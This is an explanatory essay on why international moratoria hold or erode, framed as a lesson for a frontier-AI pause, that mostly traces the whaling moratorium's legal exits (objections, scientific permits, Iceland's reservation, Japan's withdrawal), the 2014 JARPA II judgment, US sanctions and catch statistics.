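# Why international moratoria on whaling, Antarctic mining and geoengineering held or eroded, and what this implies for a pause on frontier AI

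## What is an international moratorium, and when does it count as holding?

An international moratorium is an agreement among governments to halt some activity, which they present as open to later review, whether or not it has an end date. Governments have agreed to moratoria on commercial whaling and the trade in light weapons, among other things, sometimes even though some states wanted to continue. Three older cases have a record long enough to study, and they bear on current proposals to pause frontier AI, which would halt or tightly cap the development of models more capable than today's best general-purpose ones.

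The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. The moratorium took effect in 1986 and is still in force. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in autumn 2026, Grenada withdrew a draft resolution that offered a path back to commercial whaling (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). But Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, some under scientific research permits, according to the campaign group EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024).

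In 1991 the Consultative Parties, the states with decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty, adopted a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. It entered into force in 1998, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. Nobody had mined Antarctica commercially before then, and companies have put little pressure on the ban since.

Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Between 2012 and 2024, sponsors or hosts called off several small outdoor experiments in this field, although no binding treaty forbade them.

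Supporters of restraint count all three moratoria as successes, which seems odd because whalers still hunt for profit, hardly anyone has tried to mine Antarctica, and geoengineers stopped without a treaty obliging them to. Before we ask which design features made these moratoria last, we need to establish what kind of restraint each one is and what "lasting" would mean for it.

### Moratoria, bans, appeals and cancellations

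A moratorium and a ban differ less than the words suggest. The whaling moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018), the whaling treaty's annex of detailed rules. The paragraph sets commercial catch limits at zero for the 1986 season "and thereafter". It also commits the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. This promised review makes it a moratorium. A ban, such as the Antarctic mining rule, is a prohibition that continues until the parties (the states that a treaty binds) agree to change it. In law, though, the whaling rule also continues until the Commission changes it, so the moratorium differs from a ban mainly in what its supporters told the states that disliked it.

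A non-binding call for restraint creates no legal duty at all. The Commission has issued several of these beside its binding rule, because the rule does not bind Norway. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), members complained that Norway had again raised its whaling quota, despite resolutions in 1995, 1996 and 1997 calling on it to stop at once. Appeals of this kind can still do some work. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, points to the halt on nuclear testing that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council announced before negotiations on a test-ban treaty began. (Diplomats call such announcements moratoria too, although a government can revoke its own announcement whenever it likes.)

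Restraint is weaker still when sponsors cancel their own project. The cancellation stops one team's experiment, but it doesn't bind other teams, or the same team if it finds new money the next year.

### Whom a treaty binds, and how states get out

International law has no legislature that can impose a rule on an unwilling state. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Once a state has consented, it must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. How a state can exit a moratorium therefore depends mostly on how much it consented to, and for how long.

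A hypothetical case helps show how states can avoid a moratorium. Ten states fish the same stock of cod and together land 100,000 tonnes a year. State A lands 30,000 tonnes, State B lands 20,000, and the other eight land the rest. All ten belong to a fishing treaty, and its commission can change the catch limits by a three-fourths vote, which means eight votes when all ten take part. In 2030 the commission votes to set the limit at zero. An eleventh state that never joined the treaty may fish as before.

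State A voted against the halt. Within the period the treaty allows, it files an *objection*, a formal notice that exempts it from the decision. A keeps its seat and its vote, and can lawfully go on fishing. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) works this way, allowing ninety days for the first objection and further time for other governments to follow.

*Withdrawal.* State B missed the deadline for objecting, so it leaves the treaty. This can be quick. A government that gives notice under the whaling convention by 1 January is out on 30 June. Withdrawal is much harder under the Vienna Convention if a treaty has no exit clause. The state must either get the consent of all the other parties, or give twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

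*Reservation.* Two years later, State B wants to regain its vote without being bound by the halt. It applies to rejoin with a reservation, a statement made on joining that excludes or changes one of the treaty's obligations for that state. Treaty law generally permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat its object and purpose. When a treaty sets up an international organisation, as this one does, the organisation must normally accept the reservation. If the commission accepts it, State B will be in roughly the same position as State A.

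*Amendment.* Eight of the ten states decide that the cod have recovered enough and vote to raise the limit from zero to 15,000 tonnes. The halt ends without anyone leaving or breaking a rule. If the treaty required all parties to agree to such a change, any one of them could keep the halt in place.

In 2030, the commission could instead have given the halt an expiry date, so that it ended after five years unless members renewed it. Opponents would then only have to wait.

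Governments have used several of these routes around the whaling moratorium. Norway objected to it, Iceland has a reservation to it, and Japan left the treaty in 2019, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a summary by NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency.

### Review dates and expiry dates

People often confuse a review date with an expiry date. A review date is the date from which the parties must or may reconsider a rule, which stays in force meanwhile. An expiry date is the date on which a rule ends unless the parties renew it. If the parties cannot agree, the default is that a rule continues after a review date but ends on an expiry date.

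In the fishing example, three of the ten states can keep the halt in place if it has a review date, or end it if it has an expiry date. Suppose the halt has a review date, and in 2035 seven states want to end it and three want to keep it. Changing the limit takes eight votes, so the halt continues. Now suppose the halt expires unless eight states vote to renew it. If seven states want to keep it and three want it gone, the halt ends.

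The whaling moratorium had a review date of 1990. Members never reached the three-fourths majority needed to set other catch limits, so the limit stayed at zero after that date. A ban on commercial whaling in the Indian Ocean, in the same Schedule, also outlasted its review date. The Commission was due to review that ban in 2002. It agreed that year to continue the ban and did not discuss whether to set another review date.

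According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the ban on Antarctic mining has no time limit and stays in force unless the parties adopt a change under strict rules. From 2048, any Consultative Party may request a conference to review the protocol, which many people mistakenly take to mean that the ban expires after fifty years.

Some moratoria have fixed terms. West African heads of state signed a moratorium on importing, exporting and making light weapons on 31 October 1998, and ECOWAS's *Evaluation of Implementation of the Moratorium During the First Three Years* (2001) describes it as "renewable after three years". Its supporters had to secure agreement again in 2001 to keep it in force, whereas the whaling moratorium continues unless its opponents get it lifted.

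### Four tests of holding

Whether a moratorium has held depends on which of four tests we apply. The narrowest is the legal test of whether *the rule stays in force*. A rule can stay in force while exempting the largest producers, so the second test is whether *the states that matter stay bound*, meaning those with the means and the motive to carry on. Neither of these measures conduct, so the third test is whether *the activity falls*. The fourth is whether *the purpose is served*, meaning the reason for having the moratorium.

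In the fishing example, the purpose is to let the cod recover, which biologists believe requires a total catch below 20,000 tonnes. The four tests can then easily give different results.

| What happens after the vote | Rule in force? | States that matter bound? | Catch falls? | Cod recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A objects and raises its catch to 45,000 tonnes; the other nine stop | Yes | No | Yes, by 55% | No |
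| All ten accept the halt, but crews fish in secret and falsify their logbooks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The halt expires in 2035, but high fuel prices keep the boats in port | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| All ten stop fishing, but warmer water kills the young cod | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The whaling moratorium most resembles the top row. The rule is in force but does not bind Norway, Iceland or Japan. Even so, the number of whales killed fell by about 82%, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, according to Commission figures given in Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*. These figures don't show how much of the fall the moratorium caused, and they exclude any decline before 1986.

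Whether a moratorium has achieved its purpose depends on whose purpose is meant. In the preamble of the whaling convention, governments said they wanted to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". EIA credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several great whale species, which would make it a success at conservation. But a government that joined for the sake of a sustainable industry could consider the moratorium's forty years a failure.

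The mining ban easily passes the two legal tests. The test of falling activity hardly applies, because there was no mining to reduce. The legal tests don't apply to the cancelled geoengineering experiments, so one can only ask whether the activity stopped and whether anyone has started it again.

### Why easy obedience reveals little

Even a halt that passes all four tests may not be evidence of good design. Suppose shoppers had stopped buying cod in 2029 and the boats were already idle when the commission voted. All ten states would obey, the stock would recover, and no state would use its right to object. This would not show that generous exit rights are harmless, because no state had wanted to leave.

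*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, which is conformity between behaviour and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the degree to which the rule brings about the desired change in behaviour. Raustiala noted that for most of the whaling treaties' history, total quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, and the quotas changed almost nothing. A rule can also change behaviour when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit on a motorway, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without one.

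Governments tend to sign treaties they expect to be able to keep, which makes the problem worse. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties without much enforcement and inferred that enforcement matters little. They compared this to judging the effect of cuts in a school's music budget by counting the orchestra's wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

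As a remedy, Downs and colleagues proposed accounting for a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves governments from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of two states cutting tariffs, deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the deal. The threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why full compliance with a shallow agreement is poor evidence of how well states would comply with a demanding one.

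Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. A lack of pressure to break a rule also doesn't prove that the rule has no effect. Companies may have stayed out of Antarctica partly because the ban made prospecting there pointless. Still, evidence about exits, review dates and penalties has to come mainly from cases where a government wanted to continue the restricted activity and was able to. Whaling was such a case from the start, as Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium within the time allowed.

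## How could countries keep whaling lawfully under the moratorium?

Governments that wanted to keep whaling after 1986 rarely had to break the rules. The entries in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* add up to about 48,800 whales that Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Iceland and South Korea killed between the 1985/86 season and 2022 by routes that the whaling convention left open. The same list has only 172 illegal kills by member states, nearly all of them South Korean. The true number is probably higher, because the key in the Commission's *Total catches since 1986* says the figure covers only cases that reached its infractions sub-committee. Not all of the 48,800 were killed lawfully, however. An international court ruled in 2014 that a Japanese programme that killed about 3,900 of them did not qualify for the exemption Japan had claimed.

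### Paragraph 10(e) and its review clause

The rules on which whales a ship may kill are in the convention's Schedule, not its main text, and the Commission can amend the Schedule without each government having to ratify the change. The whaling treaties of 1931 and 1937 had contained their own conservation rules, as the International Court of Justice noted in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The Schedule let governments halt commercial whaling by a vote instead of negotiating a new treaty. They would probably not have given a majority this power over them without a way to opt out.

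A simple majority settles most questions in the Commission. The three-quarters needed to change the Schedule is a share of the votes cast, under Article III of the text in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), so abstentions don't count. (Some secondary accounts wrongly give the threshold as two-thirds.)

Supporters of a moratorium reached that threshold in 1982. They added paragraph 10(e) to the part of the Schedule that sorts whale stocks into categories. The older rules there allow whalers to hunt a stock that is close to the size at which it yields the largest sustainable catch, but not one that is more than 10% below that size. Paragraph 10(e) overrides these distinctions and sets the commercial catch limit at zero for every stock. For instance, the Schedule still classes the fin whales between East Greenland and Iceland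 as a stock that could support a managed hunt, but lists their catch limit as zero.

The zero limits took effect about three years after the vote, from the 1985/86 season for pelagic whaling (by factory ships and their catcher boats on the open sea) and from the 1986 season for coastal whaling.

The moratorium is two sentences long, and the second is the review clause with its 1990 deadline. It requires the Commission to make a "comprehensive assessment" of the moratorium's effects on whale stocks and to consider other catch limits. The Commission could do both and still leave the limit at zero, and the clause sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

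The Commission's Scientific Committee produced a formula for calculating safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure, and the Commission accepted it. Yet the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1999* (1999) shows that members would not consider catch limits above zero until they had finished other work, including the design of an inspection and observer system. Members negotiated over that system from 1994 until they gave up in 2006, according to EIA. Governments that had hoped to resume whaling after 1990 therefore needed some other legal basis.

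### Objecting in time: the Soviet Union, Norway and Japan

If one government objects to a change in the Schedule within the first ninety days, the others get another ninety days to object, or thirty days from receiving the last objection if that is later. The extra time lets a government avoid being the only one to stop whaling while its competitors continue.

Paragraph 10(e) came into force on 3 February 1983 for every member except the four that had objected. Peru withdrew its objection that July, long before the zero catch limits began to apply.

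A state that can lawfully keep whaling won't necessarily do so. The Soviet Union used its objection for two Antarctic seasons, killing 3,028 minke whales in each, and then stopped. The Commission's list shows no Russian catch since then except by indigenous hunters in Chukotka, in the far north-east. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia, which took over its membership, ever withdrew the objection, so Russia could resume commercial whaling today without breaching paragraph 10(e).

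Norway needed two objections to keep whaling lawfully. Its 1982 objection exempted it from the moratorium's zero catch limits. But in 1985 the International Whaling Commission classified the minke whales of the north-eastern Atlantic as a protection stock, and the Schedule separately forbids commercial whaling on protection stocks. Norway objected to that classification too, and the Commission's *Annual Report 1998* (1998) gives both objections as the basis for Norway's hunt.

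Norwegian whalers killed 752 minke whales in 1986 and 1987. Facing possible US sanctions, the government then ended the programme but kept its objections. In 1993 it authorised commercial whaling again, and whalers caught 157 whales that year. The annual catch passed 600 in 1998 and peaked at 736 in 2014.

An objection under the convention needs no justification and never expires. A country that objects to the moratorium's catch limit of zero has no Commission limit at all, because no other limit replaces it. Norway sets its own quota, which was 1,157 whales for 2024, according to EIA. It calculates the quota with a less cautious version of the Commission's formula than the one members have approved.

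Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection, in two Antarctic seasons and two coastal ones. In 1986 it agreed to withdraw the objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. The withdrawal took effect in May 1987 for pelagic whaling, in October 1987 for coastal hunting of minke and Bryde's whales, and in April 1988 for coastal hunting of sperm whales. Article V of the convention does not provide a way to renew an objection after the filing period ends. Japan therefore could not resume whaling under its objection, as Norway did, because Norway had never withdrawn its own.

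### Special permits

Japan's fleet returned to the Antarctic for the 1987/88 season, this time with a special permit. Article VIII of the convention lets a government issue these permits to its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many whales they may kill and on what conditions. Whales killed in accordance with the article are "exempt from the operation of this Convention", including the moratorium.

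The duties that come with a permit are light. A government must report each permit to the Commission at once and pass on its scientific results at least once a year. The permit holders must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so selling the meat is lawful. Since 1979 the Schedule has also required governments to submit proposed permits to the Scientific Committee for comment, but the Committee cannot refuse them. Most of its members are scientists nominated by governments, and when they disagree, the Committee generally doesn't adopt the majority's view as its own.

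The exception for scientific permits predates the moratorium. The 1937 whaling agreement contained a similar clause, because commercial whaling was legal then and scientists needed an exception to take a protected species or an out-of-season specimen. Once the commercial limit fell to zero, a permit became the only way most members could lawfully kill whales, apart from aboriginal hunts.

Several governments soon used the article. South Korea issued permits for 69 minke whales in 1986. Iceland, which had not objected to the moratorium in time, killed 362 whales under permits between 1986 and 1989. EIA reports that it exported most of the products to Japan, although a 1986 resolution had called for governments to use them mainly at home. Norway killed 289 whales under permits between 1988 and 1994, and in the last two of those years it also hunted commercially. Japan used the article far more.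 By the time its last permits ended in 2019, it had killed 17,637 whales, or 95% of all those killed under special permits since the moratorium began.

The review clause in paragraph 10(e) helped Japan justify its first programme, JARPA. The stated aim in its 1987 research plan was to estimate the number of minke whales in the southern hemisphere, to give the Commission a "scientific basis" for settling its disagreements about the moratorium. The assessment promised in the clause required data, which Japan proposed to collect by killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It later dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke sample to 300, then raised it to 400 from the 1995/96 season. Over 18 seasons the programme killed about 6,800 minke whales.

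### The case against JARPA II

In November 2005 Japan launched a second phase, JARPA II, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of the first, which took place thirteen months later. The new plan had no end date, more than doubled the minke target to 850 a season, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. The whaling convention has no tribunal of its own, so the case could proceed only because Australia and Japan had both made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. Japan argued that an exclusion in Australia's declaration covered the dispute, but the court rejected this.

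Japan based its defence on the wording of Article VIII, which begins "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention" and allows a government to set whatever number of whales it "thinks fit". Japan at first described the article as "free-standing", meaning that special permit whaling lay entirely outside the rest of the treaty. Each government would then have a right to license research whaling regardless of the moratorium or other members' disapproval. During the case Japan conceded that the article must be read consistently with the convention's other provisions, but maintained that it was still an exemption from them.

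Australia replied that Article VIII was a limited exception, which governments could not use in a way that undermined the moratorium. New Zealand pointed out that the article goes on to exempt whales killed "in accordance with the provisions of this Article", words that would be unnecessary if the opening phrase had already exempted all permit whaling from every rule.

The judges took a position between the two sides. They agreed with Japan that the moratorium does not apply to whaling that meets the conditions of Article VIII. But whether a hunt is "for purposes of scientific research" could not, in their view, depend simply on what the government issuing the permit thinks. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) sets out a test with two steps:

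1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. If so, are its design and implementation, in the use of lethal methods, reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

This test avoids some questions that a court would struggle to answer. The judges did not define science, and they rejected four criteria that Australia had proposed because these described good research rather than research as such. They did not ask whether JARPA II's objectives were worth pursuing, or whether officials privately wanted to keep the whaling industry alive. Selling the meat did not disqualify the programme either, but a government may not raise money for research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs.

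JARPA II passed the first step but failed the second, largely because of its target and catch numbers. The table compares the programme's targets with the catches in the Commission's list. The Commission's catch figures are slightly higher than the court's because they include whales that the crews killed and then lost.

| Species | Target per season | Killed 2005/06 | Killed 2010/11 | Killed 2012/13 | Killed in all nine seasons |
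|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850 | 856 | 171 | 103 | 3,893 |
| Fin | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Humpback | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minke catch came near the target only in the first season. Japan kept the same targets and objectives, but told the court that it could get meaningful results from a much smaller catch. The judges reasoned that if this was true, the targets were larger than the research required.

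Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The objectives of the two phases overlapped so much that they could not explain why the second needed twice as many minke whales. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to yield the information it wanted. Experts for both sides agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it arrived at the minke figure. The judges accepted that researchers could obtain some of the data only by killing whales, but found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could reduce the number killed. After the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's stated objectives.

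The court found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits did not fall under Article VIII and that Japan had therefore breached paragraph 10(e). It read the moratorium as covering all whaling except genuine research under Article VIII and aboriginal subsistence hunting, so it did not need to prove that JARPA II was commercial. It reasoned that a government could otherwise invent another category of whaling and escape the treaty.

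Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought the case reflected a deeper disagreement about the convention. Australia and New Zealand thought its meaning should change with attitudes to whaling, while Japan thought it was still a treaty for managing a resource, as it had been in 1946. Owada shared Japan's view. The majority tried to stay out of this dispute by saying that whaling policy was not for the court to settle, which may be why it looked so closely at sample sizes.

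The court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan to the Scientific Committee. The committee had no power to stop the programme, so Japan could follow the review procedure and still run a programme that the court held to be outside the exemption. A pause on frontier AI that let each government license its own research would face much the same difficulty.

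### What the judgment changed

The court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. It declined Australia's request for a general order against permits that are not for research, because every party was already obliged not to issue them. Article VIII did not change, and Japan could still design another programme.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. In 2015 it started a new programme there, NEWREP-A, although according to Hakai Magazine the Scientific Committee had not approved it. Japan killed between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons, matching its planned catch much more closely than it had under JARPA II. That was well below JARPA II's target of 850, but more than the roughly 200 whales a season that JARPA II killed in its last four years, just before the judgment.

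The ruling did not cover Japan's permits in the North Pacific either. Whalers killed 196 whales there in 2014, the year of the ruling, and Japan later replaced its programme there with NEWREP-NP. The ruling seems to have made Japan plan its research whaling more carefully, without making permits much harder to use.

### Leaving and coming back: Iceland

Iceland had missed its chance to object, so the moratorium bound it as soon as its research whaling ended in 1989. Iceland left the convention on 30 June 1992. The Commission rejected its first two attempts to rejoin with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), then readmitted it on those terms in October 2002.

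Iceland's reservation is more conditional than an objection. Iceland promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006. After that, it would still not authorise it while members were making progress in negotiating the management scheme for future whaling, which included the inspection system. This second promise would lapse if members completed the scheme and then failed to lift the moratorium within a reasonable time. Iceland also said it would never allow commercial whaling without a sound scientific basis and effective enforcement.

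These terms may have made the reservation easier for other members to accept, but they did not delay Iceland for long. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006, the year the negotiations collapsed. It had already returned to whaling under special permits, which the promise did not cover, and it killed 200 minke whales under them between 2003 and 2007. By 2022 it had killed 1,000 fin whales and 454 minke whales under the reservation.

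Eighteen governments, including those of Australia, Britain and the United States, formally protested against Iceland's reservation, and many members considered it contrary to international law. They had reason to worry about the precedent. The convention gives a government a few months to object to a new rule, but this deadline means little if the government can later leave, rejoin and exempt itself. Iceland did spend ten years without a vote in the Commission, but the protests did not stop its whaling or lead to its removal from the Commission.

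### Leaving for good: Japan

When one government gives notice that it is leaving the convention, the others have a month after receiving a copy to give their own notice and leave on the same day. Like the extra time for objections, this means no government has to stay bound by rules that no longer bind a rival.

Japan's latest attempt to have the moratorium lifted failed at the Commission's meeting in Brazil in September 2018. On 26 December, Japan announced that it would leave, complaining that the Commission had neglected its duty to promote sustainable hunting. It left on 30 June 2019, and did not have to prove a breach by anyone else, pay compensation or obtain consent to do so. Its whalers began commercial hunting in July.

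Because Japan has left the treaty, it needs no exemption from the zero limit, and the Scientific Committee no longer reviews its plans. Japan's Fisheries Agency sets the quotas. According to EIA, they allow up to 187 Bryde's whales, 25 sei whales and 142 minke whales a year, with 59 fin whales added in 2024. But leaving may not have ended all of Japan's obligations. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to cooperate in conserving whales, and EIA argues that Japan broke it by not telling the Scientific Committee about its plan to hunt fin whales.

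Japan killed fewer whales after it left the moratorium. Its whalers took between 270 and 307 a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with 640 under special permits in 2018 (counting the Antarctic season that ran into 2019). The catch fell because Japan gave up Antarctic whaling when it left and chose to hunt only in its own waters. The main legal difference is that Japan can now call the hunt commercial.

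### Aboriginal subsistence whaling

Indigenous and some other local communities also hunt whales under the moratorium, in Alaska, Chukotka, Greenland and Bequia, an island in St Vincent and the Grenadines. The Commission sets catch limits for this aboriginal subsistence whaling under paragraph 13 of the Schedule, by the usual three-quarters vote, whereas governments that object, issue permits or leave choose their own limits.

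For 2019 to 2025, the International Whaling Commission allowed Alaskan and Chukotkan hunters to land up to 392 bowhead whales in total and to strike up to 67 a year, plus unused strikes carried over from earlier years. A strike is any hit with a weapon, so the count includes whales that escape wounded. Bequia's limit was 28 humpbacks over the same seven years. Communities must use the meat locally, and hunters may not kill calves or the mothers accompanying them. The hunt may take at most 90% of what a healthy stock could sustain, and the limit for a depleted stock must allow it to recover.

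Paragraph 13 has a review clause almost identical to the moratorium's, with the same 1990 deadline. The quotas' expiry dates mattered more, because a community could lose its right to hunt if a quota ran out and members failed to agree on new figures.

In 2018 the Commission reduced this risk. From 2026, a quota is to continue for another six years, instead of expiring by default, if four conditions are met: the Scientific Committee advises that it will not harm the stock, scientists have developed a suitable method for calculating the limit, the country concerned has not asked for a change based on need, and the Commission finds that the hunt is continuing as before.

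### Catches by route

Whaling under objections accounted for 57% of the whales killed outside aboriginal hunts between 1985/86 and 2022, and whaling under special permits for 38%. Much of the objection total comes from the first two years, when the Soviet and Japanese fleets were still hunting on a large scale. By 2022 nobody was using special permits. That year Norway killed 581 whales under its objection, Japan killed 270 outside the treaty, and Iceland killed 148 under its reservation. In 2023 they killed 507, 294 and 24 respectively, according to EIA.

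Governments also moved between routes, which the totals don't show. Norway went from objection to special permits and back. Japan switched from its objection to permits within a year, and from permits to commercial whaling within days. Closing any one route would probably have reduced the catch by less than that route's total, because the same whalers could have used another.

The table totals the entries in the International Whaling Commission's list. It leaves out small catches by other non-members. The figure for Japan's special permits includes the 3,911 whales killed under JARPA II.

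| Route | Country | Years with catches | Whales killed, 1985/86 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway | 1986–87, 1993–2022 | 16,127 |
| Objection | Soviet Union | 1985/86–1986/87 | 6,056 |
| Objection | Japan | 1985/86–1987 | 5,519 |
| Special permit | Japan | 1987/88–2019 | 17,637 |
| Special permit | Iceland | 1986–89, 2003–07 | 562 |
| Special permit | Norway | 1988–90, 1992–94 | 289 |
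| Special permit | South Korea | 1986 | 69 |
| Reservation | Iceland | 2006–22, with gaps | 1,454 |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | Japan | 2019–22 | 1,136 |
| **All of the above** | | | **48,849** |
| Aboriginal subsistence (agreed limits) | Greenland (Denmark), Soviet Union/Russia, United States, St Vincent and the Grenadines | 1986–2022 | 12,558 |
| Reported illegal catches | South Korea, Norway | 1991, 2000–22, with gaps | 172 |

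## Why did whaling shrink without ending?

Whalers killed about 703,000 whales in the 1960s, or roughly 70,000 a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s*. In 2023 they killed 1,213. The moratorium cannot have caused most of this decline, because about four-fifths of it came before the Commission voted in 1982, when catches had already fallen to between 13,000 and 15,000 a year.

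Catches then fell steeply again. The table's totals for 1986 to 2022 are sums of the entries in the International Whaling Commission's catch lists. They include aboriginal hunts and reported illegal catches, but not Indonesia's small hunt, for which the Commission has only unofficial figures.

| Year | Whales killed | Largest catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (yearly average) | about 70,000 | |
| Early 1980s | 13,000–15,000 | |
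| 1986 | 6,718 | Soviet Union 3,197, Japan 2,769 |
| 1987 | 1,849 | Japan 1,082, Norway 373 |
| 1988 | 658 | Japan 241, Soviet Union 150 (aboriginal) |
| 2005 | 2,314 | Japan 1,243, Norway 639 |
| 2022 | 1,372 | Norway 581, Japan 270 |
| 2023 | 1,213 | Norway 507, Japan 294 |

### Scarce whales and shrinking markets

By the 1960s whalers had depleted the large species so badly that whales were hard to find, and cheaper substitutes for whale oil and bone were reaching the cosmetics, food and textile industries. The Commission also tightened its rules before the moratorium, for instance by barring factory ships in 1979 from hunting any species except minke whales. Demand for whale meat lasted longest in Japan, but it fell there too, from more than 200,000 tonnes in 1962, when other meat was scarce, to about 2,000 tonnes a year now.

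The moratorium's direct effect is clearest in countries that did not exempt themselves. Brazil and Spain were still whaling in 1983, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, but neither appears in the Commission's list from 1986 on. South Korean whalers killed 760 minke whales in one year around 1981. They took 69 under special permits in 1986 and have had no lawful catch since.

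These industries were small, however. Soviet, Japanese and Norwegian commercial whalers killed about 92% of the whales taken in 1986, and their governments had all objected to the moratorium. By 1988 all three fleets had stopped commercial whaling, though the moratorium did not legally require them to. American sanctions were much of the reason they stopped.

Today, weak demand seems to limit Norway's catch more than any law does. Norway's government allowed its whalers 1,641 minke whales in 2026, but they caught 418, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), an American campaign group, argues that government subsidies sustain what remains of commercial whaling. If so, catches would be even lower without them.

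But the market depends partly on the moratorium. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, prohibits commercial trade in the whales that the moratorium covers. Norway, Iceland and Japan have reservations that exempt them from this ban for several species, so they can trade those species with one another, but they cannot sell to most of the world. An investor in a new whaling fleet would therefore have few potential customers.

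### How American sanctions worked, and why they stopped working

The United States had two laws it could use against whaling countries. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Secretary of Commerce certifies that a country's nationals are fishing in a way that "diminishes the effectiveness" of a conservation agreement. The president may then ban imports of fish products from that country, but doesn't have to.

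The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 took away that discretion in whaling cases. Once the Secretary had certified a country, the government had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half, and revoke the rest if the country had not changed its behaviour within a year. Both laws applied whether or not the whaling was lawful, so a country could exempt itself from a Commission rule by objecting and still face American penalties for ignoring it.

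Japan had a lot to lose, because its trawlers caught large quantities of fish off Alaska. It had objected both to the moratorium and to an earlier zero catch limit for sperm whales. In November 1984 Japan and the United States made a deal. Japan would keep its sperm whale catch within agreed limits and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States would not certify it.

Conservation groups sued to force the Secretary to certify Japan anyway. They argued that any catch above the Commission's limits diminished the effectiveness of the whaling convention, so the law required certification. Two lower courts agreed, but in June 1986 the Supreme Court reversed them five to four in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society*. The majority reasoned that Congress had not defined "diminish the effectiveness", and that the Secretary could reasonably conclude that Japan's promise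 to stop would protect whales better than a penalty. The dissenters thought Congress had made the penalty mandatory to prevent this kind of bargaining.

Within days Japan gave notice that it would withdraw its objection. The bargain worked in that Japan's annual catch fell by more than 90% between 1986 and 1988. But it did not cover special permits, which Japan began to use as soon as its commercial whaling in the Antarctic ended.

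Washington also used these laws against the other two fleets. It certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing allocation. The Soviet government said that year that it would suspend Antarctic whaling, but its fleet was ageing, so the sanctions may only have hastened a decision it would have made anyway. Norway announced a halt soon after the United States certified it in 1986.

The Packwood-Magnuson threat then disappeared because American boats were taking over the fishing grounds that foreign fleets had used. By 1988 the United States had hardly any foreign fishing allocation left to withhold, so Japan lost little when President Reagan barred it from fishing in American waters that year over its research whaling.

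That left import bans, which presidents were reluctant to use. A ban would have hurt allies and American importers, and might have broken trade rules. In 1991 an international trade panel had ruled against an American embargo on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. The United States certified Norway again in 1993, Japan in 2000, and Iceland in 2004, 2011 and 2014, but no president ever banned imports over whaling. After the 2011 certification, President Obama told officials to raise whaling with Iceland and to consider whether visits there were appropriate. Norway's commercial catch roughly quadrupled in the five years after its 1993 certification.

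### False catch reports

The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale before the moratorium, and other governments did not learn the extent for decades. In 1961 its fleets killed 9,619 humpback whales south of New Zealand and reported 302. From the end of the Second World War until Soviet commercial whaling ended, they killed roughly 534,000 whales and omitted about 179,000 of them from their reports to the Commission.

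Soviet planners set production targets for the fleets and rewarded crews who exceeded them. The fisheries ministry built new factory ships against the advice of its own scientists, and captains filled them by taking protected species. The inspectors on board worked for the same government. Fleets from different countries began exchanging observers in 1972, and false reporting then declined, though it did not stop at once.

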